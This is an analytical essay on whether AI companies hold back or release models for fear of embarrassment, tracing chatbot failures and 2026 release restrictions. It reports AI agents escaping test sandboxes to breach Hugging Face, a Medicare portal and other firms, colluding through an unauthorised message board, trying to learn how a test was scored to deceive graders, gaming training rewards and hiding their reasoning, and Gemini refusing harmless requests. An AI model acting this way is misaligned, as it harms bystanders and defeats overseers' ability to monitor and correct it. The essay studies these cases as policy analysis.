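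The remarks from December 2022 are better evidence than these later ones, because nobody yet knew how well ChatGPT would do. Even then, executives had a reason to tell their staff that Google had been careful rather than slow. Still, three senior people gave reputation as a reason for the delay, at least one of them before hindsight could have influenced him. All three were talking about errors a chatbot makes in front of a user, such as false or foolish answers.

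By the end of January 2023 Google had told one of its AI teams to prioritise a response to ChatGPT, according to an internal memo described by Fortune (2023). It announced Bard on 6 February, and Alphabet's shares fell after a factual error appeared in the promotional material. In early March employees were still questioning Pichai about Bard after a demonstration that Mollman (2023) called "demoralizing". Google nevertheless opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

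Pichai acknowledged on television in April that Bard still made things up, adding that "no one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem", as Murray (2023) reported. Google had added a button that let users check Bard's answers with an ordinary search. Four months earlier, unreliable answers had been one reason to keep the chatbot from the public. With a rival to compete against, Google was now offering it to the public even though the problem remained unsolved.

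Google's later failures followed a similar pattern, with one partial exception. In February 2024 Gemini, the successor to Bard, drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers and refused some harmless requests. On 22 February Google stopped it from drawing people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become far too cautious. Brin conceded in March that Google had messed up, according to Fortune (2024).

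Google didn't let Gemini generate images of people again until late August, starting with paying customers. The six-month delay was long for this industry, and it is some evidence that embarrassment can still hold back a feature. But the chatbot stayed online, and Google released new Gemini models in the meantime.

Google's retreat on AI Overviews was even shorter. The company began showing them to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and they soon included advice to put glue on pizza and eat a small rock every day. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote on 30 May that the system had presented jokes and satire as fact, especially for odd questions that few serious pages answer. She added that nothing quite compares with having millions of people try a feature with new searches. Google limited which queries produced an overview and relied less on forum posts. By October it had extended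 AI Overviews to more than 100 countries.

### Grok

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised extra checks on such changes and a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock, and it started publishing Grok's system prompts.

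On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text there. The company presented its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July. On 12 July it apologised and said that the underlying language model wasn't to blame, and that a faulty update, active for 16 hours, had given Grok instructions that led it to echo extremist posts by users.

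Tay and Grok failed in much the same way, by repeating hatred picked up from users of the same social network. Microsoft waited nearly nine months before releasing a successor, whereas xAI waited a day. The character of the companies could explain this difference, since Musk had advertised Grok as less politically correct than its rivals and xAI probably had less of a respectable reputation to lose. Grok 4 was also nearly ready by 8 July, and a finished model is harder to postpone than a planned one. The severity of the failures can't explain the difference, though it might for Tay and Bing.

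xAI's case only partly supports the rival view. The company continued to release models, but the checks it promised in May didn't prevent a worse failure in July, so a company can keep releasing models after an embarrassment without learning much from it.

### What changed after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, Microsoft and Meta removed the products that had embarrassed them, and Google kept its chatbot away from most of the public. Afterwards, none of the companies in the table removed a whole product for long. They limited conversations, switched off a feature or deleted posts, and usually released something better within months. OpenAI followed the same pattern in 2025, when it rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update in April and released GPT-5 in August.

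Rivalry is the most obvious explanation. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single capability index. The lead among released models on that index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. A company that withheld its best model for six months, as long as Google withheld Gemini's pictures of people, would have missed three or four of those changes. Google, which had held back LaMDA, released Gemini 3 to billions of users in November 2025. The company called this its fastest deployment ever into Search, according to Fortune. About two weeks later, Altman told OpenAI's staff that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT".

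People also became more used to AI errors. Pineau pointed out that Galactica's invented facts, which shocked people at the time, would hardly have been news a year later. Once everyone knows that chatbots make things up, another false answer attracts less attention, so the visibility penalty falls even if no rival is about to release anything.

We can't separate these two effects by date, because ChatGPT brought both at once. People won't forget that chatbots make mistakes, so the penalty for those mistakes should stay low, but a new kind of failure could shock them as much as Galactica did. Rivalry keeps companies releasing models publicly only while the race stays close and their competitors keep releasing too.

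Epoch's index is good evidence that companies kept releasing strong models. Because it covers only released models, it doesn't show how much stronger their internal ones were.

### Releasing often and disclosing less

Companies have also become quicker to explain public failures. Meta did not say why it withdrew Galactica, while Google took a day to explain Gemini's pictures and xAI took four to explain Grok's posts. These explanations are useful, but they risked relatively little further embarrassment, because the public had already seen the failures.

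AI companies seem to have become less open about their models more broadly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about how they build their models and what happens once people use them. The average was 40 out of 100, a marked fall from the year before, according to Stanford News' *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). xAI, which had been the quickest to release a successor, was among the least open, with a score of 14. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) noted that xAI shared no information about its models' risks or what it did to reduce them.

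The index is a rough guide to the effects of embarrassment. The scores cover matters such as training data and environmental impact, which a company may keep secret because of rivals or copyright lawyers rather than reporters. The researchers also changed the questions between editions, so scores may have fallen partly because the test got harder. Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports, while the index team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The companies that wrote their own reports had more chance to point out what they had disclosed.

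Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than those with consumer products. The gap was especially large for what goes into a model, such as its data, where the four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points on average. Fear of embarrassment is a poor explanation for secrecy about training data, even though mistakes in consumer products are more likely to make headlines.

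### Releases that never happened

Seven failures are too few to support a statistic, and these seven are included because they became famous. They leave out companies that had a model ready but never released it because they feared bad press.

Looking only at public failures could badly understate the effect of embarrassment, because it leaves out companies that never released a chatbot. Suppose 20 companies each have a chatbot ready. Twelve keep theirs internal for fear of bad publicity, and eight release theirs. Three of the eight chatbots fail in public, and all three companies release a successor. Anyone who studied only those three companies would conclude that embarrassment hardly matters, although fear of it stopped 12 of the 20 releases.

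We know about LaMDA because Google had already announced it and somebody gave CNBC a recording or an account of the staff meeting. Smaller decisions usually leave no public record, but Taylor mentioned one in passing to Lambert. Before Galactica, Taylor and his co-founder had wanted their website, Papers with Code, to host AI models for other researchers. Meta owned the site, and its leadership didn't support the idea because hosting the models might have exposed the company to legal risk. There had been no failure or press criticism beforehand. The service never launched, and Hugging Face built the popular one instead.

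## Why new frontier models were held back in 2026

Between April and November 2026, the public learned of six times a company or the US government held back all or part of a frontier model. These decisions test the objection more directly than the earlier scandals did. Most came with an official reason, and none of those reasons was embarrassment.

### Six decisions, from Mythos to the November pause

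| Date | Model | Who had access | Stated reason | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners | Skill at getting past cyber defences | Yes, from 24 February |
| June | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 was public until a US export-control order restricted both | National security | Unclear |
| Summer | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved customers at first | A request from the US government | Unclear |
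| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | The public, with limits on cyber features | Danger of serious cyberattacks | Yes, after a partial pause in August |
| 28 September | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release | Researchers' safety concerns | Unclear |
| 30 November (announced) | New frontier models from Anthropic | No general release | Safeguards against misuse below standard | Yes, with limits on one model |

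Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview, its best model, for at least five weeks when the company revealed it in April. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic held it back partly because, by its own account, the model was extremely good at getting round cybersecurity defences. Anthropic did this even though it had loosened its own rules in February, when, according to The Next Web, it dropped its 2023 pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures in place and promised only to match its competitors' efforts.

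On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which belongs to the same class of models as Mythos. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes Mythos 5 as the version without safeguards, which Anthropic had judged too great a cyber risk for the public. The US government restricted both versions that month. The newsletter raises the concern that people might easily "jailbreak" Fable, or bypass its safeguards, and so get much of what Anthropic had tried to hold back. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release.

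Users of Fable 5 also criticized Anthropic for quietly downgrading certain requests, and Fortune reported that the company was changing course within days of the launch. Users who aren't told that an answer has been weakened can't distinguish a safeguard from a fault, so the developer and everyone else learn less from their reports. Embarrassment pushed Anthropic to correct a practice that was damaging the feedback from public use.

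OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved customers because the government asked it to. Before releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, the company found that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks and then introduced new safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI released the model to the public in September but reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

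OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This concern was different from the one about Astra's cyber features, since a model can attack computers because a criminal asks it to or because it goes beyond what its user asked for.

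The last decision is easy to misread because some news reports confused the three measures announced in Amodei's essay of 30 November, only one of which was about public release. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests so that the company can block them. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

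The third measure was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the next model. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident caused the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller research projects continued and that the release pause covered some of the company's frontier models.

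### What employees told Axios

Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills reported that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether such models should ever be released. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) reproduces the article's opening, which says many employees no longer believed the companies could release their most powerful internal models safely. "Many" is vague. More than two dozen people is a lot for a news story but a small part of two large companies, and the most worried employees may also be the most likely to talk to a reporter.

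The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. Another option under discussion was to keep future frontier models internal. Business Today mentions a compromise in which the companies would offer the models' abilities through products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians without releasing the full models to the public.

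The main worries were technical. The sources said that advanced models were learning to game their training rewards and increasingly hiding their reasoning. IBTimes UK relays accounts of tests in which the models had become difficult, or at times impossible, to control.

Keeping a model internal wouldn't prevent the company from losing control of it, much as Patel argued, and stopping training would address that danger more directly. Internal-only use does prevent strangers from misusing the model and avoids public scandals, while letting the company keep a valuable research tool. So the employees who favoured it may have had reasons besides fear of losing control.

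Anthropic's spokesperson rejected the idea that an internal model is automatically safe and said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Neither spokesperson made clear whether future models would stay internal.

Yeni Şafak also notes that some employees feared executives would put profits before safety. They worried that their employers would release too much. We would not expect to hear this from employees of companies that had already decided to hold models back for fear of bad headlines, though it doesn't show what the executives wanted.

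The reaction in Washington put pressure on companies to withhold models. Neera Tanden, a former adviser in the Biden White House, argued that companies shouldn't release technology they can't control, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. Andrew Curran, who comments on AI, wrote that people he knew at the companies had begun to change their minds in June, as models became more persistent. This is only his impression of people he knows, but if it is right, the mood changed well before the press coverage.

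### Why a restriction doesn't reveal its motive

A company that uses a model itself but withholds it from the public may fear either misuse or embarrassment. Misuse, like embarrassment, comes mainly from outside the company, since a company can vet its own staff. A company worried only about crime would therefore restrict the same models in the same way as one worried only about bad press.

In the earlier model of the company's choice, public release has an expected cost of *q*(*h* + *V*), where *q* is the chance of a serious failure, *h* is what the harm would cost the company, and *V* is the visibility penalty. Suppose restricting a model to vetted partners cuts *q* from 0.2 to 0.02. One company expects *h* to be 100 and *V* to be 10, and another expects the reverse. Restriction saves each of them 19.8, so both restrict, and outsiders see the same decision from both.

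OpenAI released Astra to the public but limited its cyber features, which fits fear of misuse better than general fear of looking bad. Rude or foolish answers are embarrassing but mostly harmless, while helping a competent hacker is harmful but may never make the news. A company concerned mainly with its image would put more effort into preventing the foolish answers.

Limiting only a model's cyber features is better evidence of a company's motive than withholding the whole model from the public, but how much better is a matter of judgement. Suppose fear of misuse and fear of embarrassment seem equally likely at first to be the main motive. If either would lead a company to withhold a model nine times out of ten, seeing it do so leaves the odds even. If a company that feared misuse would limit only cyber features 60% of the time, and one that feared embarrassment would do so 20% of the time,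 then seeing such a limit makes misuse three times as likely as embarrassment to be the main motive. These percentages are invented, and the 20% could be too low, because a company that feared embarrassment would also want to avoid the scandal if someone used ChatGPT to shut down a hospital.

### Attributing the causes

This table gives a judgement of how strongly the evidence supports each cause. More than one can be at work in the same decision.

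| Decision | Misuse danger | Government order | Failed safety tests | Commercial reasons | Embarrassment pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Strong | None known | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Moderate | Decisive | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| GPT-5.6's first customers | Moderate | Strong (a request) | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| GPT-6 Astra's cyber limits | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
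| GPT-6.1 Astra | Weak | None known | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Anthropic's November pause | Strong | None known | Strong | Weak | Moderate |

Anthropic may have restricted Mythos Preview because of the danger of misuse, but the main rival explanation is a shortage of chips, which reduced the revenue it gave up by doing so. About two months later, the company released Fable 5 with added safeguards. We would expect this if the danger was real and Anthropic could reduce it, but also if Anthropic had found more chips. A lasting fear of scandal is harder to reconcile with such a quick release.

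The order on Fable 5 is the clearest case. Anthropic had already released the model when the government restricted it, so embarrassment can't have been Anthropic's reason for the restriction. The order could still make developers more afraid of embarrassment in future. If publicly demonstrated jailbreaks prompted it, Anthropic lost customers because people outside the company had found a fault, which is close to the punishment predicted in the objection. Another developer might decide to release its next model to fewer people.

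OpenAI may have drawn a similar conclusion about GPT-5.6. The company could in principle have refused the government's request, but it had good reason to agree because it had just seen a rival receive an order. If so, it acted out of fear of the government rather than fear of a visible failure, since GPT-5.6 hadn't yet failed publicly.

OpenAI's own assessment of the cyber risk and the narrowness of the limits both suggest that GPT-6 Astra was held back over concerns about misuse. Misuse was probably not the only reason. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", which Axios took as a sign that the model was misbehaving as well as powerful.

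Of OpenAI's decisions, halting the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most likely to have been motivated by fear of embarrassment. The company was already facing a Senate inquiry over the Hugging Face break-in. On the day it halted the rollout, the research lab Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce didn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but said they resembled earlier activity that it had confidently attributed to the company. Another incident involving an OpenAI model would have been very damaging at that time.

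The Hugging Face break-in would have made OpenAI more careful even if nobody outside the company had found out, because it showed OpenAI what its models might do. A visible failure both teaches the developer something and embarrasses it, so to separate the two effects we would need to know what OpenAI would have done if it had learned of the break-in privately. The nearest thing to evidence is that it released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after halting GPT-6.1. That looks more like a company that had repaired a fault, or moved on to a better model, than one that had become afraid to release models.

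It is harder to say why Anthropic paused. In August, according to Axios, the company said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By the end of November it had paused releases. Amodei said this was because the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". By his account, the models had improved faster than the safeguards, so the August statement could have been sincere.

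A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic had become more exposed to bad news by listing its shares on 19 November, shortly before the Axios report appeared on 24 November. Amodei wrote only that the pause was recent, so it isn't clear whether it began before the report. If it did, the report can't have caused it, unless Anthropic acted after hearing from the reporter. The separate delay to pretraining seems to have begun before the report, because Business Today mentioned it in its summary of the report.

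Commercial advantage is an unlikely motive for the November pause, because Google had just released a strong competitor in coding, which brings in much of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and its product teams had stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In November it was moving more than 100 other employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These reassignments show that Anthropic was serious, since a company that cared only about appearances could have announced a pause without them. They don't show whether it wanted to prevent harm or another scandal, because reassigning engineers would make sense for either purpose.

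Anthropic's limit on its own employees' use of one model is better evidence of why models were held back. People outside the company can't misuse a model they can't access or post its answers, so neither ordinary misuse nor ordinary embarrassment explains the limit. Anthropic most likely feared what the model might do by itself. That fear could include bad publicity, since internal tests had led to several headlines that summer.

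Amodei wrote that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice in ways that aren't obvious. The June order was an obvious case of circumstances leaving it no choice, but pressure from lenders, insurers or government officials could have forced a decision without appearing in a company's public explanation.

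### Evidence that would tell the motives apart

Companies' official explanations are weak evidence of why they hold models back, as Meta's conflicting reasons for restricting LLaMA showed in 2023. Anthropic cited misuse in November 2026, as Meta had before it. This may well have been true, but an embarrassed company would have found the same explanation just as convenient.

Private records from before the decision would be much better evidence of the motive. Drafts of the release plan, test results and messages between executives could show whether people were discussing hackers, share prices or chips. Lawsuits sometimes make such records public years later, and leaks like the one from Google's staff meeting in 2022 can do so sooner.

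How a restriction ends can also be evidence of the developer's motives. Anthropic has said that it will resume general releases once its classifiers are good enough. If it had published a pass mark in advance, outsiders could check whether it released the models soon after the classifiers met it. A long delay after that would suggest another motive. If Anthropic lowered the pass mark because it was losing customers to a competitor, that would show that commercial pressure had outweighed whatever caused the pause.

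The terms of partners' contracts would also help show why a company held a model back. A company that fears misuse needs partners it can trust not to attack anyone, but it has little reason to stop them from publishing the model's harmless mistakes. A contract that only forbids partners to share methods of attack would therefore suggest that the company feared misuse, while a ban on all criticism would suggest that it feared embarrassment.

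What companies publish about themselves already provides some evidence of this kind. thezvi, a critic of the companies' safety plans, wrote that risk reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often reveal things that are "rather embarrassing for the labs". A company ruled by fear of embarrassment wouldn't publish them. But the companies choose what goes into these reports, and they may find it easier to admit that a model behaves alarmingly than to admit that they handled it badly.

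### The releases that continued

The public kept getting better models as these restrictions increased. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between those dates. At the start of September, Axios reported that both companies were slowing some releases and giving models to selected partners first, but that "neither is stopping".

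Google is the strongest counterexample to a general retreat. It released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, the fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October. Freedom Bunker reports that, according to Google, Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents. Two months earlier, Google had admitted that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a test, but only after a newspaper asked, according to KTVU. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all had similarly embarrassing scandals within a few months, but only Anthropic and OpenAI then held back a flagship model. Google may have had better safeguards, judged the risk differently, or been able to bear the criticism more easily.

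Google's releases also bear on Patel's prediction that companies will keep their best models once those models are good at AI research. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", and it released four frontier models soon afterwards. Google may have kept better models for itself, but finding its models useful for research didn't stop it from selling some very strong ones.

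### How far the public was behind

The dates allow rough estimates of the internal-public gap for three of these models.

| Internal model | Earliest known date | When the public got something comparable | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February, in internal use | 9 June, with Fable 5 | 15 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August, when OpenAI disclosed its cyber risk | From 3 September | At least 4 weeks |
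| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September, when OpenAI halted it | About 17 November, with GPT-6.2 Astra | At least 7 weeks |

The Mythos estimate is the most reliable because it starts from a known date of internal use. Selected partners waited between five and nine weeks, depending on when in April they got access. The GPT-6 Astra estimate starts from the first public warning about the model, and OpenAI must have had the model for some time before that. The GPT-6.1 estimate has the same weakness, and it also depends on GPT-6.2 being at least as capable as the model it replaced.

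Fifteen weeks is much shorter than the six months that OpenAI had GPT-4 to itself. But AI was improving faster by 2026, so a shorter lead could give the same advantage in capability. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a model 15 weeks ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. GPT-4's six-month lead would have meant the same advantage if task lengths were then doubling every seven months.

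The public is also further behind than the wait for one model suggests, because the company keeps building. Suppose a company finishes a better internal model every eight weeks and releases each one 15 weeks later. Its staff will usually be two models ahead of its customers. The June executive order also creates a minimum wait, since a company that gives the government a finished model 30 days before release has to hold it for at least those 30 days.

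No such estimate is possible yet for the models that Anthropic paused in November. The company hasn't said when it began using them, and Scripps News reports that Anthropic had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months. Its three measures affect the gap differently. Every week of the release pause lets the company's own models get further ahead of the public ones, while the limit on employees' use restricts the company too. The six-week delay in pretraining postpones the next model for everyone, so by itself it leaves the gap about the same.

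## What outsiders learn from failures inside companies

Models that stay inside a company still fail, and outsiders sometimes hear about it. In 2026 models at several companies got out of cybersecurity tests and into other organisations' computers, and the companies published some unflattering accounts of the incidents. So keeping a model internal may only change who gets the feedback that iterative deployment relies on, and how late they get it.

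### What employees are unlikely to find

Companies can learn from extensive internal use. Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs for escapes in July 2026, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) in one set of experiments that month. A failure that happens once in a million runs has about a 13% chance of appearing in 141,000 runs, slightly higher than in the partner trial from the earlier example.

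But employees use these models for a narrow range of tasks, mostly code and research. Few of them will ask a chatbot whether to stop taking epilepsy medicine, or spend weeks confiding in one. A company could therefore use a model internally for years without seeing the kind of mental health crises that some ChatGPT users had.

Internal models also lack researchers who choose their own questions. Outsiders need the company's permission to study such a model, and the company will usually want to know the question first. With a public model, anyone can test a hunch without telling the developer what they are looking for.

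The public also can't get used to a model it has never tried. OpenAI has made this argument. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an essay in which Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that spreading power broadly lets "more of the world" help build resilience against AI disasters. People learned that chatbots make up facts, largely by using them and noticing the errors. A published report can warn a hospital's security team about a new kind of attack, but it can't give the hospital's staff that experience of using a model.

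Some failures are more likely to appear inside a company than outside it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that only OpenAI used, running with reduced safeguards. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, millions of ChatGPT users might never have come across this failure.

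Bystanders outside the company came across the attack. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Bystanders can complain about a failure like this only if they notice it.

### When the incidents of 2026 became public

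Each lag in this table is the time between the event and the first public account of the company's part in it, except in the Australian case.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company learned | When it became public | Lag | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | About 20 July | 16 July (the break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's part) | 10 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
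| An unreleased OpenAI model posts private test results on GitHub, a site for sharing code | By about 11 May | Unclear | 20 July | At least 10 weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents get into Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | Unclear; the government heard on 10 September | 12 weeks (to the government) | OpenAI, apparently |
| Anthropic's Claude breaches three organisations | From April | During a review that ended by 30 July | 30 July | 13–17 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic |
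| Meta's Muse breaches another company | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear | Meta |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | Unclear | 18 September | 16–20 weeks | Google, after a newspaper asked |

The quickest disclosure came in the case where the victim had already noticed the attack. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and made it public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet once it found out. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials after an internal investigation, it discovered that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

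Google's disclosure also had an outside prompt, an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic's probably did too, because it came nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and few companies would search 141,000 old test runs for break-ins without a reason. Meta's incident happened during testing by an outside firm, Irregular, and Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that let the model reach the internet, according to KTVU. So Irregular might have known about the incident whether or not Meta disclosed it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* counts the Australian case among a wave of admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack.

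The GitHub incident is therefore the only one OpenAI seems to have disclosed without outside prompting. But it did so the day before its announcement about Hugging Face, when it may already have known that worse news was coming. Two months earlier, as Transformer pointed out, it had celebrated the same model's skill at mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour.

A long lag between a breach and its announcement doesn't prove that a company was hiding something. Suppose a company takes 80 days to discover a breach and another 10 to announce it. Fear of embarrassment can explain at most the last 10 days, and the company may have spent those helping the victim fix the vulnerability. Most of Anthropic's lag seems to have passed before anyone looked. For most of the other incidents, we can't separate the two periods because the companies haven't said when they found out.

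The delay matters to the victims either way, because Australia's government lost 12 weeks in which it could have checked its systems and warned others. By comparison, OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update that flattered users within four days.

The table also understates the companies' failures, since it can't include incidents that nobody found or disclosed. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to the state's attorney general, OpenAI has admitted to at least 80 incidents but hasn't answered detailed questions about them. The table lists three OpenAI incidents, less than 4% of 80.

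Some of the others have become public too, and many may have been trivial. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that every major AI developer had found the same one. No court has tested the allegations. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, the company also published a framework for disclosing incidents on 16 September, promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", which covers the cases a company would find easiest to leave out.

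### What the developers learned

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs before the attack on Hugging Face that models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that this behaviour had emerged in the company's research more than two months before the attack.

This resembles the GPT-4o case, in which OpenAI released the update despite its testers' unease. In both cases, OpenAI had some of the information it needed, and outsiders made the problem impossible to overlook. A company that keeps its failures private avoids scandal but loses this pressure to act.

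Still, OpenAI changed its practice without having to release the model. The plan in its technical report includes tighter limits on what research agents can reach, regular security tests, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, changes to training, and a central process for handling incidents. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the internal model that had done most of the damage. It also withdrew the model involved in the GitHub incident, improved the safeguards, and then let employees use that model again.

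Outsiders can less easily tell whether the repairs work, because the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had agreed not to assess them. The public mostly has to rely on what OpenAI says.

The companies have also let outsiders publish things about their internal models that no customer could have discovered. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR published the results in May and said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In a later review of Anthropic's data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, partly because AI was helping. That would be hard to measure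 from outside, even with many people using Claude.

These findings count against the claim that companies disclose embarrassing things only if customers have already seen them. But the findings come from companies that chose to take part. thezvi values the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, but doubts that anyone could write a rule for such reports that xAI or Meta couldn't evade if they wanted to.

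### Restricted release to partners

Partners who test a model before release can spot failures that its developer missed. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Developers want this kind of feedback, and OpenAI didn't need a public release to get it.

Partners can also see more than customers do. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it a version with the guardrails removed and let it read the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information (METR, 2026). Legal review might serve to protect trade secrets, but a communications team looks after the company's image, so its role in the approval at least hints at pressure to avoid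 embarrassment.

Such terms aren't unusual. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A partner bound by terms like these may be very good at reporting faults to the developer but unable to tell anyone else about them.

Partners are also limited by what they set out to measure. METR began testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol handled software tasks, and published its post on 26 June. Less than two weeks later, copies of the same model joined hundreds of other agents on an unauthorised message board. Nobody can predict what hundreds of agents will do together from how well a model does individual tasks.

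### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the attack while its own inquiry was still under way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

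Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents, which were taking a hacking test, had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. Early reports had noted that Hugging Face hosted the answers, so it was natural to assume that the agents were looking for those. A developer that assumed this might respond by hiding the answers better, which wouldn't address agents that try to deceive whoever grades them.

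This was a success for outside scrutiny, and few public failures have received as careful an explanation. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI except computing credits. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work with the reasoning intact, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. Their report ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own to 37 (Fortune, 2026).

The outsiders depended on OpenAI at almost every step. The original plan gave them two days at its offices. For their first two visits, they had about 285 records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and provided 1,196 records chosen by a simpler and broader search. They then expanded and revised the report significantly. OpenAI deserves credit for agreeing to this, but if it had stopped after the second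 visit, the report would have been poorer and readers might not have known what was missing.

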